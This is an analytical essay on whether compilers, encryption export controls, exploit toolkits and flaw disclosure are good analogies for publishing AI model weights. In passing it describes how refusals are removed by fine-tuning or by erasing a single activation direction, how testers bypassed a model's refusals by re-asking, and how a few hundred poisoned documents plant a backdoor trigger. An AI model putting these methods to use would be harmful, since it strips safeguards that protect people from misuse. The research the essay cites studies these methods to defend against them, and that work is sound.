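# Compilers, cryptography, exploit frameworks and full disclosure as analogies for releasing AI model weights

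## The dispute over releasing model weights and how to test an analogy

Training an AI model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds. Some developers publish these weights, which lets anyone download, run and modify the model. Such a model is usually called open-weight, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service that its developer runs or licenses.

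People who disagree about whether developers should publish weights often reason from older software. They cite compilers, which turn human-written code into code a machine can run; encryption software, which the United States treated for decades as a sensitive export; and Metasploit, a free toolkit of working attack code for security testing. They also cite researchers who publish the details of software flaws for everyone, including attackers. These cases are attractive as evidence because they are old enough to have a record of what went wrong and what didn't. Whether that record applies to weights depends on what releasing them gives people.

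### What a downloader gets and what the developer gives up

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, reported to the president on open-weight models in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report is no longer current policy, but its account of what people can do with open weights still holds. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machine or a rented one without sending any data to the developer. They can also change the model, mainly by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new material, such as text in a language the developer neglected or a hospital's own records.

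Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, the trained habit of declining harmful requests. It takes far less money and expertise than training a model from scratch, and whoever does it can pass the altered copy on, so the next user need not repeat the work. It can happen by accident too. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards through harmless-looking fine-tuning, and standard tests often missed the change. Sometimes no fine-tuning is necessary. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, it occasionally refused, and the testers got past this by asking again, as they report in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

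The developer of a closed model can log and filter requests, ban accounts, change the model when somebody gets around its safeguards, and, as a last resort, switch it off. Release ends all of this for copies already downloaded. The developer can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to switch to it. Taking the file off a website does little once people have copies. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Licence terms are also weak. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work, which Meta's licence forbade.

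Large commercial hosts, however, know which models they are running, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Safeguards on closed models also fail, because users find prompts that get around them. The difference in how reliably open and closed models refuse requests is therefore one of degree, but a developer can withdraw a closed model and has almost no way to withdraw an open one.

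The same facts also benefit users of open weights. AISI, whose own researchers need weights for some of their safety work, says users can host a model privately, adapt it to particular tasks, and build on a stable version that no provider can alter or retire. A clinic that relies on an open model, for example, can keep using it even if the developer wants to withdraw it.

### The letter of 24 July 2026 and Amodei's reply

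The dispute intensified in July 2026 after the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were due to be published at the end of that month. It performed nearly as well as the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration considered responses, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

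On 24 July a group of technology companies answered with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the letter had 25 signatories on the first day, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. By 2 August 235 companies had signed, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, but Anthropic still had not.

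Most of the Microsoft letter is about economics: cheaper AI, more competition, and customers who are not tied to one supplier. On security, the signatories concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still favor release, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that many outsiders will find and fix problems that a single company would miss, since open-source software "demonstrated that transparency can be more secure than obscurity". They add that closed models can be breached, or can fail in ways outsiders never see.

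Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), a post on Anthropic's website. He rejects a ban outright. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and observes that forbidding US businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. But he disputes the security argument that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite at least as likely. For example, a capable enough model might help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while defence would take years of manufacturing and logistics even in the best case. Amodei would have governments require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and act on the results.

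Critics, including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its closed-model business. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argued that Amodei's proposals would remove what makes open models good. The signatories also have interests, since several of them sell the chips and cloud services on which open models run, but neither side's interests determine who is right.

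The two positions are closer than the publicity suggested. Both sides accept that release is irreversible, and neither wants a ban. The signatories wrote that defenders need access, which is not quite a claim that defenders gain more from it than attackers. The two sides disagree about who benefits, a factual question on which neither text offers much data. Both instead argue from other fields, the companies from the history of open-source software and Amodei from the slowness of vaccination campaigns.

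### Marginal risk

The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do by other means, so a tally of the bad things people have done with open-weight models would not settle the question either. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk for deliberate misuse and allow comparisons with closed models or with older technology such as web search.

Suppose investigators trace 100 break-ins in a year to one open-weight model. If all 100 attackers would otherwise have used an older tool to the same effect, the release added no break-ins. If only 10 would have succeeded without the model, the release added 90. The investigators' files would look the same in both cases, because they record what the attackers used but not what they would have used instead.

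The marginal risk also depends on what the release is compared with. Suppose 10 of the 100 attackers could have succeeded with older tools, and 60 could have done so by tricking a closed model. The release then added 90 break-ins compared with older tools but 40 compared with a closed release, so two people could cite different figures in good faith. The estimate should also count defensive uses. If defenders used the same weights to prevent 95 other break-ins, there would be five fewer break-ins overall, even if the release added 90.

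Kapoor and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models, looks for evidence of added risk, assesses how easily new defences could counter it, and states the assumptions. They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six could therefore show, on its own, that open models had increased the danger, though this does not make the studies wrong.

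They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had Metasploit and fuzzers (programs that feed software malformed input until it breaks) and defenders could use the same tools. They judged the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because fine-tuned image models can depict a specific person, an amateur can operate them, and many run on a laptop or phone.

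The procedure has held up better than the low rating for software flaws, which dates from February 2024 and depends on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. That assumption needs rechecking now that AISI finds the best open-weight models only months behind closed ones at hacking tasks.

The NTIA adopted the same approach after a public consultation that drew 332 comments. It counted a risk as marginal only if open weights increased it more than closed weights did, other technology did not create it equally, and future releases would add to the risk from models already released. Using that test, the agency found the evidence available in 2024 insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, monitor how quickly open models caught up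 with closed ones, and be ready to act. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the report in January 2025. The agency had also worried that proof that a model was too dangerous to release might come only after its release. That concern still applies, because researchers mostly study models that are already public.

Marginal reasoning has a weakness when everybody uses it. If ten developers each publish a model slightly more capable than the last, each can truthfully say that it added little, even though together they may have added a great deal. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, go further and would have researchers ignore the thought "someone else will publish it soon" entirely, and ask instead which decision they would want the whole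 field to make. This seems right for setting a norm, but it is less useful to a single developer whose competitors have already published.

### How an argument from analogy works

An argument by analogy usually starts with two things that are alike in some known respects. The older one has a further feature, so the newer one probably has it too. In the letter of July 2026, the older thing is open-source software, the newer one is open-weight models, and the further feature is that openness improved security.

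Counting likenesses is a poor way to judge such an argument, because a likeness may be irrelevant to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a counterexample. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody concludes that congruent lines do, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans flock.

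The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The shared features must be causally related to the outcome in the older case, and the newer case must not be known to lack any feature essential to that relation. British liability law illustrates these conditions. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, partly because the consumer had no chance to inspect the contents. Judges later extended the rule to a firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. They refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, who had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A crane resembles a lift more than a bottle of ginger beer does, but this did not matter because the rule depended on the chance to inspect.

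According to the encyclopedia, Hesse's causal condition is too strict in general, because it would exclude analogies in mathematics and inferences from strong statistical patterns whose cause is unknown. But it is about the right standard for the history of software, where there are too few cases for statistics and only an explanation of why each turned out as it did can carry over to model weights.

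Applying the test to the letter means asking why openness helped software security where it did. If it helped because strangers could read the code, spot a mistake, correct it and get the correction to users, then each of those steps needs a counterpart for model weights, which are a file of numbers. Using the word "open" for both does not show that those counterparts exist.

When OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it called the policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from the reporting of software flaws. Critics of the policy drew their arguments from the same field. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that both sides had borrowed ideas without anyone checking whether their assumptions held for AI. They tentatively thought that publication helps security less in AI than it does with software flaws.

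The choice of comparison can settle a policy before anyone looks at the details. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024) presents the case for export controls on open models as a choice between two precedents, the export of nuclear weapons and the Cold War bans on public-key cryptography, which now underpins online banking. But an analogy that fits poorly can still be informative. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that compares AI with nuclear technology, finds that authors often learn from the differences, such as why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

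### Six questions to put to each case

Six questions cover most of the features that plausibly produced the outcomes in the older software cases. Several come from Shevlane and Dafoe's list of factors that determine whether publication helps attack or defence.

One way to test an analogy is to ask whether each artefact supplies skill or only serves skill the user already has. A compiler is useless to someone who cannot write a program, whereas a finished exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to make a system do what its owner does not want, may work for someone who does not understand it. Publication makes the most difference to people who can use something they could not have produced, and that group grows as the thing becomes easier to use. Where model weights fall on this scale depends on what the model can do. A model that completes lines of code for a programmer is close to a compiler,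 while one that plans and carries out a break-in on request is closer to an exploit and may supply even more skill.

One way to test an analogy is to ask whether people could have got the item elsewhere, since withholding it delays only those who have no other route to it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists the other routes to a capable model: building one, stealing the weights, distilling a hosted model, buying access through an intermediary, or using a comparable foreign release. Governments and organised criminals can pursue several of these at once, but a volunteer who maintains free software usually cannot.

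*Who gained more, and how soon?* Commey formalizes this question by assuming that a group without access finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate $\lambda$ per year. The chance that it has one by time $t is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. If the AI model is worth $q$ to the group, immediate release adds an expected $q e^{-\lambda t}$ at time $t$, which is the AI model's value times the chance that the group would still lack a substitute.

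Commey's baseline sets the rate at 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, release is worth about 39% of $q$ to the attackers and 50% to the defenders. These rates are assumptions that nobody has measured. If they are right, secrecy holds back defenders more than the attackers it targets.

Commey says explicitly that the calculation does not show that release is better. Opportunists, who would misuse a readily available model but would never search for one, have a substitution rate near zero, so release gives them nearly all of $q$. Another drawback is that nobody can undo a release. Giving defenders early access is a possible compromise, but it gives them a head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute or the model is released publicly, whichever comes first.

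*Could anyone repair the weakness that the release exposed?* Software makers can often patch a flaw within weeks, and automatic updates then carry the patch to users. Other weaknesses can't be fixed this way. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and the only full fix was to replace the locks in each building. Shevlane and Dafoe expect much misuse of AI to be as hard to fix as the locks, or harder. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch.

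Nobody can recall or monitor model weights once they are on private machines, and the same is true of any file that people can pass around. The older cases differ less from weights in this respect than one might expect. This makes it more important to ask whether flaws can be repaired, because a copy that nobody can recall does little harm once the flaw it attacks is fixed.

One test of an analogy is how much it would cost someone else to build the released item independently. If a competent person can rebuild something in a week, withholding it delays others by about a week. Capable models are expensive to train. Meta's Llama 2 series took 3.3 million hours of processor time, which Kapoor and colleagues priced at about $6 million at February 2024 cloud rates. Modifying a finished model costs a small fraction of that. The high cost of training makes withholding more effective for a model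 than it could be for a short program. It also means that a single developer who publishes a model gives every downloader something that hardly any of them could have afforded to build.

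## Compilers: general-purpose tools, source code and binaries

A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into a binary, a file of numeric instructions that a processor can carry out. It checks that the text follows the language's rules, works out which operations each statement requires, and writes instructions that have the same effect. Compiling removes the programmer's comments and most of the names that made the text readable. Anyone who has the binary can run the program, but finding out how it works takes skill and patience. The GNU project has given away its C compiler, GCC, since 1987, and people have used it to build much of the software on the internet as well as a good deal of malware.

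People apply the compiler analogy to model weights in two ways. Some liken a model to the compiler itself, a neutral tool whose makers nobody blames for what others build with it. This version bears on what the law should regulate. Others liken training to compiling, which makes the weights a binary and raises the question of whether outsiders can check what they have downloaded.

### The model as a neutral tool

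Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, came close to making the compiler comparison in November 2023, when the European Union was considering rules for general-purpose models. He wrote that nobody regulates the C programming language on the grounds that people can develop malware with it, and that governments instead ban the malware and strengthen networks. In the same statement, reproduced by Willison (2023), he said that language models offer a higher level of abstraction than C and that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework". Mensch named the language and not its compiler, but C code does nothing until a compiler translates it, so the argument is the same. A month earlier, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), he had put the responsibility for safety on the developers who turn models into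 applications. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, similarly argues that no single law governs how companies build computers, while the law punishes people who commit crimes with them.

*What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) develops the argument further. Jeremy Howard, who co-authored an early paper on the staged training that language models still go through, was writing about SB 1047, a California bill on large models that the governor vetoed later that year. He distinguishes releasing a model (giving its weights and code to someone else) from deploying it (running them in a system whose outputs affect something). The weights are a list of numbers, and the first ten in Meta's Llama 3 70B all lie between −0.0016 and 0.0025. The code that runs them is under 300 lines long and mostly multiplies and adds. Harm therefore requires deployment, so Howard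 would apply the law there, including to systems that a company runs only internally.

Howard also bases an argument on how developers make models. They generally spend more than 99% of the computing on a base model, which learns only to predict missing words and so becomes what he calls a general-purpose computation device. Other people can then fine-tune it with little computing, in directions the developer did not choose. His example is Qwen 2 72B, a model from China that repeated the government's positions on Taiwan and Xinjiang. A fine-tuned version called Dolphin, trained for about 0.03% as long as the original, described the mass detention of Uyghurs. Howard points out that under a threshold the bill's sponsor had announced, Qwen's developers would have been responsible for Dolphin's behaviour.

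Part of this argument would apply equally to a computer virus on a disk, which is also a list of numbers that does nothing until somebody runs it. Howard accepts that people can do harm with weights, so his case depends on the law being able to act usefully at deployment. It probably can when a bank or a hospital deploys a model. But someone who runs a downloaded model at home to write ransomware is also deploying it, and will not submit the system for testing. Police can prosecute that person afterwards, if they find them.

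Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, shares Howard's preference but allows an exception. In *Responsibility follows control* (July 2026), he argues that responsibility should fall on whoever controls each decision: the model's developer for testing, the product builder for permissions, and the user for deliberate misuse. He accepts that release may be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control, so he would let a government block a release if it made catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and if blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that point, but he thought one eventually would.

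### What the user still has to know

Nobody has needed such an exception for compilers. Malware authors use the same compilers as everyone else, but by the time they compile a piece of ransomware, they have already worked out how it will spread, encrypt files and collect payment. The compiler only translates their code into machine instructions, which they would otherwise have to write by hand.

Models differ from compilers in degree, since compilers also increased the number of people who could program. Mensch's phrase about a higher level of abstraction is fair but incomplete, because a language model can accept a description in English and return the program. The user may therefore need to know what the program should do but very little about how to write it.

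Experiments on programming give some idea of the size of the effect. In *Studying the Effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners in Introductory Programming* (Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues, 2023), 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 worked on 45 short Python exercises. The half who could use Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, completed 1.15 times as many exercises as the others and scored 1.8 times as high. They did no worse when they later had to modify code by hand.

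In a more recent experiment, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a Python library they had never used, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On a quiz about the library afterwards, they averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant therefore let people produce working code that they understood less well, which a compiler can hardly do. Neither experiment involved malware, and both used weaker models than those available in December 2026. It is hard to say how far the gains would apply to a break-in, where one wrong step can end the attempt.

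Mensch has since said that models can do things no compiler does. In 2026, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*, he said that modern models can orchestrate attacks, detect vulnerabilities and suggest exploits. He was discussing Anthropic's Mythos, but said that Mistral's own models or Chinese ones could find the same vulnerabilities. This doesn't refute his preference for regulating uses, since restricting one model may achieve little if comparable ones are available everywhere. But that reason depends on availability, whereas he argued in 2023 that models did nothing that called for different rules from those for C, which is no longer true by his own account.

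### Training as compiling

The second comparison likens training to compiling. A developer starts with text that people can read and code that sets out how the model should learn from it. Training turns these into a file that a machine can run but people cannot read. This is why programmers often complain that a company that publishes only weights and calls them open source has published a binary.

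Whether the complaint is right depends partly on what "source" means. The Open Source Definition, the standard for open-source licences, requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) finds that Llama 3.2 fails this test because Meta did not release the training data. Without the data, outsiders cannot retrain the model or move it to a different architecture (the arrangement of its calculations). Nobody outside Meta could have built Llama 3 from the weights of Llama 2 in the way that Apple built its Darwin operating system from other people's published source code.

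A contributor to the Linux news site LWN takes the opposite view, arguing that the weights are the more practical source for most people who want to adapt a model, because training costs so much that even someone with the original data and code might be unable to reproduce it.

The contributor has a point about modification. A programmer can alter a few instructions in a binary, but will want the source code for anything substantial. Fine-tuning needs neither the original data nor the original training run. Howard explains that it repeats the steps of training but starts from the finished weights instead of random numbers. Those steps are to show the model an example, compare its output with the desired one, and adjust every weight slightly to narrow the gap. The person doing this doesn't need to understand what any weight does. Weights are therefore much easier to change than a binary, which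 is why removing refusals takes few resources.

Model weights are even harder to understand than a binary. A compiler follows rules, so an expert can trace each part of a binary to an operation that somebody specified. But no one wrote the steps a language model uses to do arithmetic or decline a request, because training adjusted the weights until the outputs improved. Nobel and colleagues describe the result as lossy compression of the training data, and compare recovering the data to working out a cake's exact ingredients and how it was baked from the finished cake. Publishing the data would help outsiders a good deal, but they still could not tell what the model will do by reading it, as they often can with a program's source code.

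### What can be read from weights

Anyone with the weights file can see the model's size and architecture and can compare two versions to find which weights changed. They can also run the model and record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Until recently, researchers could work out what a network does directly from its weights only if the network was small, and even then it took a lot of work.

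In late 2026 researchers found that language models can do some of this reading. Willison (2026) describes *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, by Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab, who gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of other models as plain text. According to a follow-up paper, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), Astra named the game that a small network had learned to play. Astra also edited 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, which raised that model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%.

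In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), two models decompiled a network that plays the video game Breakout into ordinary Python. The Python chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But Astra had written that network directly, from a program it had designed, so there was a program to recover. The paper concludes that the models' ability is so far limited to compiling hand-designed programs and reading the layout of a network's input layer.

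The follow-up paper also warns that an apparent success at reading weights may be a guess based on the network's shape. A network with 32 by 32 inputs and ten outputs looks like one trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, before anyone examines its weights. Still, the paper's tests with Claude Opus 5.5 did recover real structure from the weights of small image classifiers. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model to predict what a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) would output, given only its weights and an input, with accuracy reaching 99.0% on transformers it had not seen. These results are progress, but they are still far from explaining a large open-weight model from its weights.

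### Many eyes

In the 1990s, the programmer Eric Raymond gave the best-known argument for public source code: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, by Xu and a co-author, applied the saying to open models in June 2026. Howard had similarly argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that broad participation would let more people identify and counter threats, as it had in cybersecurity.

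The bug that became known as Heartbleed in April 2014 shows how public inspection works in practice. In March 2012 the volunteers behind OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, released a version that failed to check the stated length of certain messages. An attacker could send a short message labelled as a long one and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. The faulty code stayed in public view for two years before researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently. Hundreds of thousands of websites depended on the library, which had one full-time developer, and nearly everyone seems to have assumed that somebody else was reading the code. The repair took a few lines that any programmer could verify.

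In 2024, a maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, was found to have deliberately added a backdoor to it. The maintainer, who used the name Jia Tan, had contributed to the project for more than two years. The backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through their remote login service. Jia Tan hid the malicious code in binary files that looked like test data, and included a script needed to activate it in the packaged releases but not in the public code repository. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to XZ. He published his findings in late March, before the altered versions had reached most stable Linux systems.

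Public source code did not prevent either flaw, and nobody found the XZ backdoor through routine code review. It did help people diagnose and repair the flaws faster once they suspected a problem. The attacker evidently understood this and hid the payload in material that reviewers would not expect to be readable, and an open-weight model consists almost entirely of such material.

Nobel and colleagues accept that open models invite red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave, and that outsiders can publish what they find. Diagnosing the faults is harder. A model may overuse the word "delve" because of Nigerian English in its training data, for example, but outsiders can only guess without seeing that data. Repairing faults is harder still. Intel and AMD regularly contribute changes to Linux, and its maintainers can read each one before accepting it. Nobody can confidently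 propose a change to a model's weights without being able to predict its effects, and users who correct a fault by fine-tuning must do the work again when the developer issues a new version. Astra's edit to the small Qwen model suggests that this could change, but a better score on one test is little evidence of what else the edit altered.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues also doubted that the benefits of open-source software would carry over to the most capable models. They argued that faults in a model are often harder to fix than software bugs. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who has long defended open-source software, also thinks that extending the case for it to AI models may oversimplify, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* (2024).

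The many-eyes argument applies fully to one part of an open model, the software that runs it. Xu and his co-author mention bugs in this software, which is ordinary source code that strangers can read and correct.

### Behaviour that inspection misses

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 that reading source code is not always enough to tell what even a conventional program does. In his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, he described altering a C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a backdoor that accepted a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have seen this alteration, so he added a second one, which inserted both alterations whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself. Thompson could then delete both from the source code, and the old compiler binary would still insert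 them into the next compiler.

In the 2000s, David Wheeler developed a defence called diverse double-compiling. The investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, and compilation always gives the same output for the same input, the final file should match the suspect compiler's binary exactly. A mismatch means there has been tampering or something else that needs explaining.

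The equivalent attack on a model is data poisoning, in which someone plants material in the training data so that the model learns a hidden response to a trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on data that included documents made of normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every tested size produce gibberish after the trigger phrase, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An attacker may therefore need a roughly fixed number of documents rather than, as was usually assumed, a fixed share of the data. The planted response was harmless, and the experiment does not show that 250 documents would be enough to teach a model something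 more complicated, such as inserting flaws into code.

Ordinary testing would probably miss such a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until someone enters the phrase. Wheeler's defence is also of little use, because repeating a large training run costs millions of dollars, usually requires unpublished data, and seldom gives exactly the same weights. Even an exact match would show only that nobody had tampered with the training process, since poisoned data would put the same backdoor in both copies. Someone who downloads weights is therefore in much the same position as someone who has Thompson's compiler without its source code.

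Reading a model's weights helps a little in detecting tampering. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Astra spotted the poisoned model in all ten runs when a small language model was poisoned during its original training, and in seven of ten when it was poisoned through later fine-tuning. It also identified a malicious adapter, a small add-on file that alters a model, in 23 of 32 cases. It never found the trigger or described what the poisoned models would do. A warning is still useful to someone deciding whether to install a stranger's adapter, but nobody yet knows whether the method works on large models or against an attacker who expects it.

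### What outsiders have learned from open weights

Defenders of open weights can reply that all of these problems affect closed models too, and that customers of a closed service cannot inspect the model itself. Poisoned documents on the public web can end up in any developer's training data. Customers can send prompts to a closed model, but they cannot record its activations, and the provider may ban them for sending prompts it prohibits.

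Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, shows the value of access to a model's weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on harmful and harmless requests, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference was a single pattern that largely controlled refusal. Erasing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The lead author was an independent researcher, who could hardly have done this work on a closed model.

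Developers learned from the finding that refusal training was much shallower than their models' behaviour suggested. Anyone could also use the same finding to remove refusals from an open-weight model without fine-tuning.

Seger and colleagues wanted developers of the riskiest models to give vetted researchers special access instead of releasing the weights. That would allow much of this work, but the developer would choose who gets access and might not choose an independent researcher with an unfashionable idea. For models less risky than those, open weights avoid this problem with modest risk. Research on such models can also inform the design of larger ones, to the extent that they work in the same way.

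## Cryptography export controls: what they held back and what they did not

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War and several years after, the United States required licenses to export encryption, as it did for weapons. It lifted most of these restrictions in January 2000, when companies in dozens of other countries were already selling strong encryption. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, cited this history when it urged the NTIA not to restrict open-weight models. It predicted that restrictions would slow innovation and do little about the risks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had fought the encryption rules in court, made the comparison again in 2026 after the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

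The controls failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners who looked for it, but they probably delayed its arrival in the ordinary software that most people used.

### From the munitions list to the January 2000 rules

Until the 1970s, most American expertise in cryptography was inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Then university researchers began to publish important results. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), an NSA employee unofficially warned a professional society that a talk by Stanford researchers on public-key cryptography might break export law. In public-key cryptography, people publish one key for encrypting messages to them and keep another secret for decrypting them. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and went ahead with the talk. From 1980, cryptographers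 could choose to submit papers to the NSA for review, and the agency asked for only a few changes. The designs of good ciphers were therefore mostly public, and the controls applied mainly to products.

The State Department kept those products on the US Munitions List, so exporters needed a licence. It generally allowed exports of commercial products with 40-bit keys, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Encryption Export Controls*, last updated in January 2001. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which a large group of workstations could search in days by the mid-1990s. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted for its own unclassified data in 1977, uses a 56-bit key, with 65,536 times as many possible values. Exporters could send some DES software to banks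 and to American companies' subsidiaries, but not to the general public. Inside the United States, anyone could use encryption of any strength.

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting e-mail and files. Other people posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Zimmermann's own cipher turned out to be weak, so in 1992 he and volunteers in several countries replaced it with IDEA, a Swiss design with a 128-bit key. Federal investigators could treat posting such a program online as exporting a munition, and in 1993 they opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann. Prosecutors closed it in January 1996 without charging him.

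By then MIT Press had published PGP's entire source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The government did not require a licence for printed books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of a later version, corrected the scanning errors and compiled it, which gave them a working copy that nobody had exported as software.

The State Department defended this distinction between paper and disk in court. It had let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a book containing source code for several ciphers but refused to let him export a diskette with the same code. A federal judge in Washington sided with the department in 1996, accepting that it was regulating the diskette because machine-readable code would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to encrypt their messages. The diskette would have saved them only the time it takes to scan or type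 a few pages.

President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department in late 1996. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery within two years. Key recovery lets a third party obtain the key to someone's data so that police with the right authority can read it. Businesses and privacy groups objected, and the administration dropped this condition in 1998. A bill to remove most of the remaining controls gained 258 co-sponsors in the 435-member House but never became law.

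The rules of January 2000 let companies export encryption of any key length to non-government customers after a technical review, except in embargoed countries. They could also export retail products to foreign governments. People could post public source code online without a review if they sent the Commerce Department a copy or the web address and did not charge royalties on products that others made from it. They did not have to check who downloaded it. In October the government relaxed the rules further for exports to the European Union and eight other countries. That same month it chose a Belgian design for its new Advanced Encryption Standard, the successor to DES.

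### Foreign availability

Opponents of the controls argued that foreigners could buy comparable products elsewhere, which export lawyers call foreign availability. Congress had recommended in 1969 that officials take it into account, but the law behind the munitions list did not require them to. The Commerce Department's usual rules did, so Clinton suspended that requirement for encryption when he transferred it to the department. His order, which the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) reproduces, said that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from other countries. It added that disclosing the facts about availability to the public or a judge would reveal classified information.

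In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 hardware and software encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. Britain produced the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 used one of five ciphers that the researchers classed as strong, such as IDEA or Triple DES, which applies DES three times. Many of the others used ordinary DES. The researchers, based at George Washington University and a security company, appealed for information on mailing lists and newsgroups and went through trade magazines and buyers' guides, but they found most of the new entries with web search engines.

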